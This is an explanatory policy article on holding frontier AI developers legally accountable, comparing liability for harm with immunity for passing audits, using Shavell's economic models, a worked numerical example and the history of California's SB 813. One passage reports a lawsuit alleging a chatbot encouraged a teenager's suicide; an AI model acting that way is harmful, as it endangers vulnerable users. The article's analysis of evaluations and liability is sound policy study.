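# Holding frontier AI developers accountable: liability for harm versus credit for passing audits

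## What a developer can be held accountable for

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. There are only a handful, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, though each law sets its own threshold for which developers it covers. Their models write software, give advice and increasingly carry out tasks on the internet without supervision. A model might also help a thief break into a bank account, encourage a suicidal user, or take a harmful step that neither its user nor its developer intended. A legislature that wants to hold the developer accountable for such harm has to decide what should trigger the consequences.

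A developer can be held accountable for the harm it causes or for what it did beforehand. Under outcome-anchored accountability, the consequences depend on whether harm occurred and how large it was, as when a driver who hits a parked car pays for the repair. Under compliance-anchored accountability, the consequences depend on whether the developer met a standard, held a certificate or passed an audit, which is a check by an outside party against a stated standard. Similarly, a driver whose car passes its yearly inspection may keep using the road, whether or not the car ever hits anything. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Iskandar Haykel, 2025) gives the two approaches their popular names. The stick is the lawsuit after an injury, and the carrot is immunity from lawsuits for developers that accept audits or publish safety information.

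### The legal tools

Tort law, which is mostly made by judges, lets injured people sue for compensation. Its default rule is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. A driver who skids on ice and injures someone is liable if they were speeding, but not if they were driving at a sensible speed. Negligence applies to AI without a new statute. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that everyone, including companies that build models, already owes a duty of reasonable care to the people they foreseeably put at risk.

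Strict liability makes people liable for harm they cause, however careful they were. American courts apply it mainly to especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thinks courts are unlikely to extend it to AI makers if they regard AI as socially useful, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026).

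The economics of the two rules is simple enough to write down. The Harvard law and economics professor Steven Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, supposes that an injurer spends x on care, that more care lowers the probability p(x) of an accident, and that an accident does harm h. Society is best off when the total

x + p(x)h

is as small as possible. Strict liability puts exactly this total on the injurer, who therefore picks the right amount of care. Negligence arrives at the same amount by a different route. The court works out the right level of care and makes anyone below it pay, so that meeting the standard is the cheapest thing to do.

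In theory, then, negligence and strict liability lead to the same level of care. But a court can only include care in its negligence standard if it can observe it. Shavell gives the example of how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. A court can't include that in its standard, but a driver under strict liability still has a reason to look. Much of what separates a serious safety test from a feeble one is also care that a court can't observe.

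Punitive damages are sums that courts award beyond the victim's loss to punish or deter. They require an injury, but they also depend on the defendant's state of mind, such as whether it knowingly disregarded a serious risk. The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that a developer would expose itself to punitive damages if it defended releasing a dangerous model by saying it had no way to reduce the danger.

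Under the remaining tools, compliance can reduce or defeat liability. A safe harbor shields a party from some or all liability if it meets stated conditions. The RISE Act, a 2025 federal bill, would protect AI developers whose products make errors when licensed professionals such as doctors or lawyers use them, if the developers publish detailed documentation and keep it up to date. An affirmative defense is a fact that defeats or reduces a claim and that the defendant must prove. The California bill SB 813 proposed one for developers that hold a safety certificate. The two tools overlap because a safe harbor is often a defense that the defendant must prove.

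A rebuttable presumption is weaker than a safe harbor. Under such a presumption, a court might assume that a certified developer took reasonable care unless the other side proves otherwise. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats a full safe harbor against suits over users' misuse as the ideal incentive for companies to take part, and a presumption as a possible substitute. Presumptions can also work against the developer. Haykel suggests that legislatures consider one that would require a developer to prove it had reasonable safeguards in place if a victim shows that the injury resulted from a departure from industry best practice.

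Finally, a developer can be fined for breaking a rule even if nobody was hurt, just as a driver can be fined for speeding on an empty road. The European Union's AI Act, for example, allows regulators to fine companies that fail to label AI-generated content properly.

The table runs from pure outcome at the top to pure compliance at the bottom.

| Tool | Must someone be hurt? | What the developer's conduct changes |
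|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Yes | Nothing; it pays for the harm it caused |
| Punitive damages | Yes | Whether it pays extra, and how much |
| Negligence | Yes | Whether it pays at all |
| Rebuttable presumption of care | Yes | What the victim has to disprove |
| Affirmative defense | Yes | Whether the claim fails or shrinks, if the developer proves compliance |
| Safe harbor | Yes | Whether the victim has a claim left |
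| Fine for breaking a rule | No | Everything |

Most real law falls somewhere in the middle. Negligence is a mixture, because courts look to rules and industry customs when they decide what care was reasonable. A defendant that broke a safety statute is usually close to losing. But obeying the rules is by default only evidence of care, as van der Merwe and colleagues stress, and a jury may still find that the defendant should have done more. Much of the argument over frontier AI is about whether to change that default so that passing an audit would count as more than evidence.

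### Evaluations, and how they flatter

An auditor or a jury would look largely at evaluations, which test what a model can or will do, or how well its safeguards work. Testers might give a model software with a hidden flaw and see whether it breaks in, or spend weeks trying to talk it out of refusing dangerous requests (known as red-teaming). Usually the developer tests its own model before release. Outside organisations, such as the nonprofit METR, also do some of this work, but they need the developer's cooperation to get access to the model. Ramakrishnan points out that this gives them a strong reason not to upset the companies. Former employees of the companies also founded many of these organisations, and Ramakrishnan thinks it reasonable to suppose that a good number of these founders still hold shares in the companies.

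Evaluations are better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. If a model breaks into a test system, it can break into similar systems. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the tester may have given up early, written poor instructions or withheld tools that a real attacker would have. A reassuring result therefore depends heavily on which tests somebody chose and how hard they tried. What the public sees also depends on which results are published.

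In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, alleges that a chatbot encouraged him and that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to launch GPT-4o a day before a Google release. OpenAI answered that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly and that the model passed, citing its published safety scorecard. The claim that OpenAI shortened the evaluation is only an allegation, but it could be true even if the model passed.

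An evaluation is flattering, as the term is used here, if the developer chose, ran or reported it so that the model looks safer than the developer has reason to believe. This is different from lying. A company lies if its staff find that a model succeeds at 40% of hacking tasks and it publishes a figure of 5%. If the staff measured 5% after one afternoon's work, and the company published that figure although its own engineers had warned that a week's work would give a far higher one, the evaluation is flattering even if every word of the report is true. If a tester overlooks a danger that nobody had reason to suspect, that is an honest mistake, and the evaluation is not flattering.

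The most extreme case is a company that never runs the test because it would rather not know the answer. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), which compares frontier AI with four older industries, uses the phrase "strategic overlooking" in its discussion of nuclear power, and the phrase fits this case well. A rule that punishes only false statements would not cover this conduct.

### Lawsuits or inspections: Shavell's four determinants

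The choice between suing after an accident and regulating before it is older than AI. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, named four factors that determine which works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape suit, and what each system costs to run.

An earlier paper puts two of these into the formula for care. In Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, an injurer who faces only the threat of a lawsuit picks x to minimise

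x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

where q is the chance that the victim sues and y is the injurer's total assets. If suit is certain and the assets cover the harm, this is society's total again and care is right. If either condition fails, the injurer takes too little care. A regulator avoids both problems, because it can insist on a precaution without waiting for a plaintiff. Its trouble is ignorance. In the model it cannot see how dangerous each party is, so it sets one standard that suits the average party and is too lax for the most dangerous ones. Using the two together generally does best, with a standard somewhat lower than a regulator acting alone would choose, since the threat of suit leads the riskier parties to exceed it. The exception is when q or y is so low that lawsuits add nothing.

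Shavell's basic model of liability assumes that each party knows the harm it might do, but frontier AI developers often do not. They do know more than regulators, which favors liability. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) points out that developers have more and earlier information, some of it tacit and hard to hand over even under a duty to share. But how much they know depends on how hard they look for risks. Shavell's 2005 survey lists the effect of liability on the investigation of risks among the subjects that still needed research. This is a large gap for frontier AI, because the best argument for relying on lawsuits assumes that the developer has already investigated the risks.

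Whether a developer can pay for the harm it causes depends on the size of the accident. A large AI company can compensate the families of a thousand victims, but it cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth. Beyond that point, additional harm costs it nothing, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. This is one of three main reasons why frontier companies underinvest in safety, according to a post on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025). Regulation is therefore needed much more for the worst harms than for ordinary ones.

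Similarly, a developer is more likely to escape a lawsuit when the harm is less visible. If a criminal uses a model to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, as van der Merwe and colleagues note. Election interference may leave no individual with a claim. People do sue when the injury is personal and the chat logs survive. In August 2026, Axios counted a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to deaths, mental distress and other harms.

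Administrative cost seems the least decisive of the four. Lawsuits generally cost nothing until something goes wrong, which is a large advantage when millions of people drive and few of them crash. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so inspecting all of them is not an enormous undertaking. Inspections do require scarce technical expertise, but a court hearing an AI case needs it too.

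Neither liability nor regulation is therefore enough on its own for frontier AI. Van der Merwe and colleagues favor using both, and would probably choose regulation if they could have only one. That seems right, but it leaves open what the regulator should reward. If it rewards good test results, developers may produce results that make their models look better than they are.

### Finding out, acting, telling

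Shavell's comparison is mostly about how much care people take. A developer also has to learn the truth about its model and pass it on, and a rule can encourage one of these three things while discouraging another. Suppose a car owner notices that the brakes feel soft. Under negligence, a mechanic's note saying that the brakes are worn can be used against the owner after a crash if the brakes weren't repaired. An owner who has the note therefore has a strong reason to fix the brakes, but an owner who doesn't may prefer to avoid the mechanic. Ramakrishnan describes the same pattern for AI developers: records of testing can help prove reasonable care, but they also help a plaintiff prove that the company knew about the problem. A compulsory inspection gets the owner to a garage, but the owner may choose the most lenient one and not mention a noise that starts at high speed.

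Three questions therefore apply to any rule for frontier developers. Does the rule make a developer want to find out how dangerous its model is? Does it make the developer reduce the dangers it finds? Does it make the developer give others an accurate account, even when the results are bad?

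## A worked example: when the truth pays

An invented case lets us answer these questions for one rule at a time. Its numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real model.

A developer is about to release a new model. There is a 20% chance that the model is dangerous, say because criminals could use it to shut down a country's payment systems. If the developer releases a dangerous model, there is a 10% chance of an accident that does $50 billion of harm, so the expected harm is $5 billion (10% of $50 billion). The developer can make the model safe with a fix that costs $0.6 billion, and can find out whether the model needs the fix with a good test that costs $0.02 billion. This example assumes for now that the fix always works and the test is always right.

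The table gives the cost to society of the three possible courses, in billions of dollars.

| Course | Test | Expected cost of fixing | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release without testing | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fix without testing | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Test, and fix only if dangerous | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.14 |

Testing is by far the cheapest, because four times out of five it shows that the fix isn't necessary. In general, let d be the chance that the model is dangerous, r the chance that a dangerous model causes an accident, h the harm, F the cost of the fix and T the cost of the test. Testing is worthwhile for society if

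T + dF < min(F, drh)

With these numbers, the test would be worth buying at any price below $0.48 billion.

### Strict liability and the size of the developer

Under strict liability, a developer with more than $50 billion bears all the costs in the table itself, so it tests the model and fixes it if necessary. No regulator has to order the test. *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) studies this effect in general terms. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) summarises the result as showing that strict liability leads parties who care only about their average costs to learn the right amount about a risk and then take the right amount of care.

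Now suppose that the developer has only $5 billion in assets, which makes it judgment-proof. It can't lose more than that, so releasing a model it knows to be dangerous has an expected cost of only $0.5 billion. The fix costs more than that, so the developer releases the model without it.

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed such cases with a model of the same kind. If y again stands for the developer's assets, it fixes a known danger only if

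F < r · min(h, y)

Fixing a known danger pays only if the developer's assets exceed F/r, or $6 billion. A developer that hasn't tested yet compares the $0.14 billion expected cost of testing and fixing with a 2% chance of losing all its assets, so testing pays only if those assets exceed (T + dF)/dr, or $7 billion. A developer with $6.5 billion would therefore fix a danger it knew about but wouldn't pay to look for one.

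Shavell finds that the problem is less severe under negligence. Suppose the fix only cuts the chance of an accident from 10% to 2%. Under strict liability, the developer still pays if an accident happens after the fix, so the fix saves it an expected 8% of its assets. It needs $7.5 billion in assets for the fix to be worth its price. Under negligence, a developer that makes the fix has taken reasonable care and owes nothing, so the fix saves it the full 10% and $6 billion is enough.

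Limited assets also distort the decision whether to release a model at all. If no fix existed, society would gain from the release of a dangerous model only if the benefits exceeded $5 billion, but the developer with $5 billion in assets would release it for any profit above $0.5 billion. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets, which might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses.

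One remedy is to require a minimum level of assets, which would be $7 billion here. But Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that such a rule could keep out parties that ought to be in the market. A careful start-up with $1 billion could afford to spend $0.14 billion on testing and fixing its model, but the law would bar it from releasing anything. Compulsory insurance would keep out fewer developers, because a start-up would only have to afford the premium.

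### Insurance priced on test results, and at a flat rate

Developers with few assets are unlikely to buy enough insurance voluntarily. At a fair price, one equal to the insurer's expected payout, full cover for an untested model would cost $1 billion. For the developer with $5 billion in assets, nine-tenths of that premium would cover harm it would never have had to pay for without insurance.

Suppose instead that the law requires $20 billion of insurance and, for simplicity, caps the developer's liability at the same amount. The insurer sees whether the developer tested the model, what the test found and whether the developer made the fix. The fair premium is then $2 billion for a model with a known, unfixed danger, $0.4 billion for an untested model, and nothing for a model that is safe or fixed. Fixing a known danger costs $0.6 billion, which is less than the $2 billion premium. Testing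 the model and fixing any danger costs $0.14 billion on average, which is less than the $0.4 billion premium for an untested model. Even a developer with only $5 billion in assets would therefore test and fix its model, as society would want.

If the insurer can't see any of this, it has to charge everyone a flat rate. The developer then neither tests nor fixes, because doing so no longer lowers its premium and its own assets are no longer at risk. An insurer that expects this charges $0.4 billion. The expected harm returns to $1 billion, and the victims bear $0.6 billion of it because the cover is capped at $20 billion.

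Flat-rate insurance can therefore be worse than no insurance. A developer with $10 billion in assets would test and fix its model under plain strict liability, but not once the insurer bears the loss. Shavell proves that if the law makes injurers buy full cover, they take the right amount of care when insurers can observe it and no care when insurers can't.

Even well-priced insurance doesn't always give the developer enough reason to fix a danger. If the fix cost $3 billion, it would still be worthwhile for society, because it would prevent $5 billion of expected harm. But it would save the developer only $2 billion in premiums, so the developer would pay the premium and leave the danger in place.

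A cautious developer might also avoid the test because testing makes its costs uncertain. Without the test, it pays $0.4 billion for sure. With the test, it pays $0.02 billion if the result is good and $0.62 billion if the result is bad. Testing is much cheaper on average, but Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that a party that dislikes risk enough may prefer to stay insured and ignorant. They also describe an insurance policy that solves this problem by charging everyone the same premium and giving a rebate to those who learn that they are dangerous and take the extra care. In this example, the insurer would charge $0.12 billion and pay for the fix if the test showed that the model needed one. The developer would then pay $0.14 billion whatever the test found.

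Real insurers see some of what their customers do, but not everything. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to control risk outweigh the carelessness that the cover encourages. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI insurance, lists monitoring, deductibles and individually priced premiums among the available tools, but cites critics who have found insurers underpricing risk to win market share and even encouraging customers to hide information.

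### Liability only for known dangers

A legislature might think it unfair to punish a developer for a danger it didn't know about, and so make developers pay only if they knew a model was dangerous and released it anyway. A developer that never tests can't know, so it expects to pay nothing, while one that tests spends $0.14 billion on average. Every developer, rich or poor, is therefore better off not testing, and the expected harm is $1 billion.

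Subsidising the test wouldn't solve this, because the developer is mainly avoiding what it might have to do afterwards. Even a free test would carry a 20% chance of a bad result that costs $0.6 billion to deal with, or $0.12 billion on average.

A "should have known" standard removes this advantage. In the strictest version, which Shavell calls complete negligence, a party that failed to inform itself is liable for the harm however careful it was otherwise. A developer that can pay would then test, because skipping the test would mean either spending $0.6 billion on a possibly unnecessary fix or facing $1 billion of expected liability. Under a milder version, the developer is at fault for its ignorance only if the test was worth its cost. If the test cost $0.5 billion, for example, fixing without testing would be cheaper for society, and a developer that did so would not be liable.

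Under what Bajtelsmit and Thistle call the actual information rule, a court asks only whether the developer acted reasonably given what it actually knew. This rule can create liability for more than known dangers. An untested model in the example carries $1 billion of expected harm, which is more than the $0.6 billion fix, so a reasonable developer that hadn't tested would make the fix. The developer therefore tests, because testing costs $0.14 billion and making the fix without testing costs $0.6 billion.

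But suppose the chance that the model is dangerous is 10% instead of 20%. The expected harm from an untested model is now $0.5 billion, so it's reasonable for a developer that hasn't tested the model to leave it alone. The developer can again avoid liability by staying ignorant, so it doesn't test, although testing and fixing would cost society only $0.08 billion. This happens whenever the chance of danger is below 12%. The actual information rule therefore works for dangers that people already think fairly likely, but fails for those that seem remote until somebody looks. Many of the worst dangers of a new AI model are probably of the second kind.

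"Should have known" is a better standard for this reason, but a court must be able to determine which test a reasonable developer would have run. This is hard if the developer did run a test and the parties dispute whether it was any good.

### A shield for passing an audit

Tests vary widely in quality. Suppose there are two, each costing $0.02 billion. The careful test catches 90% of dangerous models, the weak one catches 20%, and neither raises false alarms. The law lets the developer choose the test for its audit and gives it full immunity if the model passes. If the model fails, the developer must fix it before release. Amounts in the table are again in billions of dollars.

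| | Weak test | Careful test |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of fixes | 0.024 | 0.108 |
| Expected harm from dangers the test misses | 0.800 | 0.100 |
| Developer's total, including the test | 0.044 | 0.128 |
| Society's total, including the test | 0.844 | 0.228 |

The developer prefers the weak test. It saves $0.084 billion, and the expected harm rises by $0.7 billion. If s is the share of dangerous models that a test catches, the shielded developer pays

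T + dsF

which rises with s. Every danger that the test finds is an expense, while every danger it misses is somebody else's problem. Under strict liability without a shield, a developer able to pay would also bear the harm from missed dangers, d(1 − s)rh. It would face society's totals and choose the careful test.

Choosing the weak test because it finds less is a flattering evaluation, even though the model really did pass.

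But even a weak audit may be an improvement for a developer that can't pay for the harm. With $5 billion in assets and no shield, the developer neither tests nor fixes, and its expected liability is $0.1 billion. The weak audit costs $0.044 billion and removes that liability, so the developer accepts it, and the expected harm falls from $1 billion to $0.8 billion. If the law required the careful test, the shield would cost $0.128 billion and the developer would turn it down. A voluntary scheme therefore can't be strict and still attract developers with little to lose, but a compulsory audit avoids this problem because developers can't turn it down.

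An insurer covering $20 billion would also care which test the developer used, because it would expect to pay out $0.32 billion for dangers the weak test missed, against $0.04 billion for those the careful test missed. If the insurer can tell the tests apart, it will set premiums accordingly, and the careful test will become the cheaper choice for the developer. If it gives the same discount for any pass, the developer will again choose the weak test.

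### A fine for a weak test

Another way to protect the quality of the test is to check it. A back-check is a second, independent measurement used to find out whether the original auditor reported truthfully. Suppose that back-checks expose a weak test 25% of the time and that the developer then pays a fine. The fine works if

fine > d(s₁ − s₀)F / b

where s₁ and s₀ are the shares of dangerous models that the careful and weak tests catch, and b is the chance that a back-check exposes the weak test. The developer saves $0.084 billion by using the weak test, so the fine must exceed $0.336 billion. If the weak test were also cheaper to run, the saving would be larger and the fine would have to rise with it.

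A fine of about $0.34 billion is small compared with the damages in this example. Strict liability could make a developer test and fix its model only if the developer had at least $7 billion to lose, because an untested model has only a 2% chance of causing an accident. The back-check exposes a weak test one time in four, before anybody is hurt. Even the developer with $5 billion in assets can afford the fine, so it has a reason to avoid it. This is the best argument for attaching consequences to the evaluation as well as to the harm.

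The required fine depends heavily on how often back-checks expose weak tests, though. If they exposed only 5%, the fine would have to exceed $1.68 billion. If the back-checkers used the same weak test as the auditor, they would miss the same dangers, and no fine would be large enough.

### Finding out without telling

None of the calculations for strict liability depend on whether the developer publishes its results. The developer that can pay tests its model because the result helps it decide whether to spend $0.6 billion, and it can make that decision in private. Strict liability therefore rewards testing and acting on the result, but not publishing it.

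Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, study how disclosure rules affect what firms learn about their products and what they tell customers. In their model, each firm can pay to learn how much harm its product will do to customers. If disclosure is voluntary, firms publish good news and keep quiet about bad news. Customers grow only somewhat suspicious of silent firms, since some of them don't know the risk. If disclosure is mandatory, customers hear everything that firms learn, but firms learn less because they can no longer hide a bad result.

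The AI example can show the size of this effect. Suppose there is no liability, and customers would pay a total of $1 billion for a model proven safe, nothing for one proven dangerous, and $0.8 billion for one they know is untested. Under mandatory disclosure, a developer that tests earns $1 billion if the model is safe. If the model is dangerous, the developer fixes it and keeps $0.4 billion. The average is $0.88 billion, so the test is worth $0.08 billion.

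Under voluntary disclosure, a developer can keep a bad result to itself, and customers can't tell its model from one that nobody tested. Suppose customers pay $0.7 billion for a model whose developer is silent, which is roughly what they would pay if two in five developers had tested. A developer that tests earns $1 billion after a good result and $0.7 billion after a bad one, or $0.94 billion on average, compared with $0.7 billion if it doesn't test. The test is therefore worth $0.24 billion, three times as much as before.

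Which rule is better depends on the price of the test. At $0.02 billion, developers test under both rules, and mandatory disclosure is clearly better because it also makes them fix the dangers they find. At $0.1 billion, they test only if they can keep bad results to themselves. Polinsky and Shavell likewise conclude that either rule can be better for society.

They find that the choice between the rules makes no difference under strict liability. Customers know the firm will compensate them for any harm, so news about the risk doesn't change what they will pay. The firm still wants to know the risk, but it neither gains nor loses by revealing it. Under negligence, firms avoid liability by taking reasonable care, so customers bear the remaining harm, and the conflict between learning about the risk and revealing it returns.

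Polinsky and Shavell find one case in which a strictly liable firm wants to publish bad news. If customers can protect themselves, a warning prevents accidents that the firm would otherwise pay for. A developer liable for attacks on banks might want to tell the banks which weaknesses its model can exploit. But Polinsky and Shavell's analysis covers only harm to customers. Most victims of a failed payment system have never bought anything from the developer, so they can't put pressure on it by taking their business elsewhere.

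Polinsky and Shavell point out that if a government could dictate exactly what firms must learn, it should also make them disclose what they learn, because the duty to disclose could no longer discourage learning. In practice, regulators know too little to set such requirements well. American rules, for example, require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. A duty to test an AI model could leave similar gaps, and a developer would have little reason to investigate them if it had to publish what it found.

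### Courts, delay and reputation

The example assumes that courts always identify the developer responsible and award the right amount. Suppose instead that victims win only one case in ten, perhaps because they can't trace the harm to a particular model. The expected liability for a known danger then falls from $5 billion to $0.5 billion, and even the richest developer leaves the danger unfixed. Courts can also wrongly find careful developers negligent, which weakens the incentive to be careful.

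A delay in damages has a similar effect. To a company that discounts the future at 15% a year, a dollar due in ten years is worth about 25 cents today. If damages arrived ten years after release, a developer would need about $28 billion at stake, instead of $7 billion, for testing to pay.

A developer that fears losing customers after an accident has more reason to find and fix dangers, but if it also fears bad publicity from a failed audit, it has more reason to choose a weak test. Suppose that each failed audit becomes public and costs the developer $3 billion in lost sales, even though it then fixes the model. The careful test fails 18% of all models and the weak one only 4%, so choosing the weak test now saves the developer another $0.42 billion on average. The fine needed to deter that choice rises from $0.34 billion to about $2 billion. Publishing audit results without protecting developers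 who report bad news could therefore make the audits worse.

Finally, some harms are too large for anyone to pay. If the accident did $5 trillion of harm instead of $50 billion, a known danger would carry $500 billion of expected harm. A developer with $100 billion in assets would count only $10 billion of it. It would still pay for a $0.6 billion fix, but it would refuse one that cost $20 billion. Insurance can't solve this, since no insurer could pay $5 trillion either. Some strict liability proposals would therefore add punitive damages to smaller accidents that the developer can pay for.

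## California's SB 813: a certificate that was meant to protect against lawsuits

In March 2025, California state senator Jerry McNerney proposed a shield much like the one in the example. His bill, SB 813, would have let a developer defeat most lawsuits over injuries that its AI model caused, if the model held a safety certificate. California enacted SB 813 in September 2026, after legislators had removed the shield.

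### Private regulators for AI

SB 813 grew out of an older proposal. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that governments should set goals for AI safety and license private regulators to work out how companies can meet them. AI companies would have to hire one of these regulators, but could choose which. The regulators would compete for customers, which would give them a reason to develop better methods.

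The policy analyst Dean Ball made the arrangement voluntary in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Developers that accepted a private body's oversight would receive protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. This is a large change from Hadfield and Clark's proposal, which requires companies to have a regulator, because the protection now has to be attractive enough to persuade developers to join.

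Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, was the bill's sponsor, which in California means the outside group that promotes it. In *Private Governance*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Hadfield and Fathom's Andrew Freedman presented SB 813 as a way to put regulatory markets into practice.

### How the certificate would have worked

SB 813 began as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep their records. McNerney replaced the whole text on March 26, 2025, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

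Under the new text, an organization that wanted to certify AI models would apply to California's attorney general. The application would have to include a plan for auditing models, handling dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and making developers disclose the risks they found. The attorney general would consider the plan, the staff's qualifications and the applicant's independence from the AI industry, but could not modify the plan. Each approval would last three years.

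The certifier would then check whether developers had taken "heightened care" and followed best practices. It would judge this by its own standards, because the bill contained none. It would also have to withdraw the certificate of any model that stopped meeting its requirements.

SB 813 would make certification an affirmative defense for a developer sued over personal injury or property damage caused by its model. The developer would only have to prove that the model was certified at the time of the injury, and the claim would fail even if the developer had been careless. The defense would not cover intentional misconduct.

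These terms were much more generous than Ball's, because SB 813 would also have protected developers when the model itself went wrong. The bill would have protected the companies that deployed a certified model and the people who used it too, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 813* (2025).

One part of the scheme did depend on outcomes, because the attorney general could revoke a certifier's approval if a model it had certified caused significant harm. The certifier could therefore lose its business over an accident for which the developer paid nothing in court. But revocation was the only penalty a certifier faced, whether the accident did $1 million of harm or $50 billion.

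### Objections to the shield

The Judiciary Committee illustrated the effect on victims with a hypothetical case. A company buys a certified driving system for its fleet, notices serious safety problems, and puts the cars on the road anyway. One of them kills a pedestrian, and the pedestrian's family can't recover anything from the company or the developer.

The committee also argued that the shield would discourage companies from looking for dangers. The shield excluded only intentional misconduct, so a company that had deployed a certified model would do better not to examine it, in case someone later claimed the company had meant to cause the harm. This argument doesn't fit perfectly with the driving example, because if the company keeps its shield after noticing the problems, it gains little by not noticing them. But a cautious lawyer might still advise against looking, since a court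 could find that a company that knew enough about the problems had acted intentionally.

Certifiers would also compete for customers, and the committee expected them to lower their standards to win business. A developer with a full shield prefers the weak test, as in the worked example, so it would pay a lenient certifier more than a strict one. The bill's main safeguard was to have each certifier audit its own board, funding and resources every year.

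Another problem was that the bill offered legal protection before anyone had agreed on what a certificate should require. The California Chamber of Commerce asked what "heightened care" meant. Three advocacy groups complained that the bill seemed to require the attorney general to approve at least one certifier, even if no applicant was good enough. Fathom told the committee that only a handful of organizations, including itself, were likely to qualify. The Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* praised the bill but warned lawmakers against prematurely creating expectations about what regulations should exist and who should certify companies.

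The Consumer Attorneys of California said that courts can already treat compliance with a good safety standard as evidence of reasonable care. If this is right, protection from lawsuits makes the most difference when the standard is bad, because that is when a court would otherwise rule for the victim.

Some liability scholars would move the law in the opposite direction. In *The Pros and Cons of California’s Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, Weil (2024) argued that developers should be strictly liable for harm their frontier models cause. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) told a state working group that insurance probably won't work without liability. Neither text is about SB 813, but the second argument applies to it because a developer that nobody can sue has little to insure, so no insurer has a reason to examine its model.

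### The case for the shield

A group of academics and civil society experts wrote to the Judiciary Committee that AI changes too quickly for traditional agencies to regulate it. They argued that independent experts could set strong standards and keep them up to date. According to the bill's findings, a lower risk of lawsuits would also encourage investment.

Fathom expected certificates to give companies an advantage in the market, so that competition would raise standards in a "race to the top". This depends on whether customers can tell a strict certifier from a lenient one. A bank buying a model could hire experts to find out, but most people who use a chatbot couldn't. Fathom also called its approach "outcome-based", meaning that auditors would check whether a model met safety goals. Developers would still be rewarded for passing the check, whether or not an accident followed.

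A better argument for the shield is that courts make mistakes. According to an article in The Dispatch, the shield attracts developers because liability law is unpredictable. A developer might believe its model is largely safe but worry that a court will blame it for misuse it couldn't have prevented. A certificate would protect that developer from a wrong verdict, but it would also protect a careless developer from a correct one. Only a demanding audit could keep careless developers from getting certified.

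### How the shield disappeared

McNerney agreed to give up the affirmative defense when the Judiciary Committee considered the bill on April 29, 2025. The committee then approved the bill 10 to 0. Under the next version, a court would presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, but any admissible evidence the court found contrary to the presumption could overcome it. The victim in a negligence suit must already prove that the developer was careless, so this presumption would probably have changed little.

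The bill stalled in the Senate Appropriations Committee in May 2025. McNerney revived it on January 5, 2026 with amendments that removed the presumption too, which ended the shield against lawsuits. The Senate passed this version by 31 votes to 7, and the bill became law eight months after the amendments.

In June 2026, McNerney added two tiers of safety standards to the bill, which a new state commission would write. The lower tier, "minimum compliance standards", would test whether an AI system met the safety requirements of state law. The higher tier, "advanced safety standards", would test whether it substantially exceeded those requirements, followed emerging best practices and achieved demonstrable results. Specially qualified auditors called independent verification organizations would apply the higher tier.

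Amendments on August 24 also removed the tiers and the seven-member commission, so neither is part of the law. The California Chamber of Commerce had doubted that the commissioners could know enough to set standards for every industry that uses AI, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The Assembly Appropriations Committee had expected the work to cost the state tens of millions of dollars.

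| Version | Effect of a certificate or audit in court | Who sets the safety standards |
|---|---|---|
| March 26, 2025 | Defeats the claim, except for intentional misconduct | Certifiers |
| May 1, 2025 | Creates a presumption of reasonable care | Certifiers |
| January 5, 2026 | None specified | Certifiers |
| July 2, 2026 | Relevant but not conclusive | A state commission, in two tiers |
| September 9, 2026 (law) | Relevant but not conclusive | Nobody has to; working groups help the state identify standards |

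### What the enacted laws do

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, a companion bill on auditors, on September 9, 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Neither law requires developers to have their models audited.

SB 813 gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to decide how an auditor can become an independent verification organization. AB 1405 gives the same agency until January 1, 2029 to open a public registry of AI auditors. From that date, anyone must register before selling or carrying out an audit of the internal controls that an AI company needs to comply with state law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

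Under SB 813, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an auditor examined the system against an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". This is close to the ordinary rule that compliance is only evidence of care. The wording covers any such audit, whether or not the system passed, so a victim's lawyers could presumably use a bad audit too. It's also unclear which standards will count. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, complained that the bill left "identified standards" undefined.

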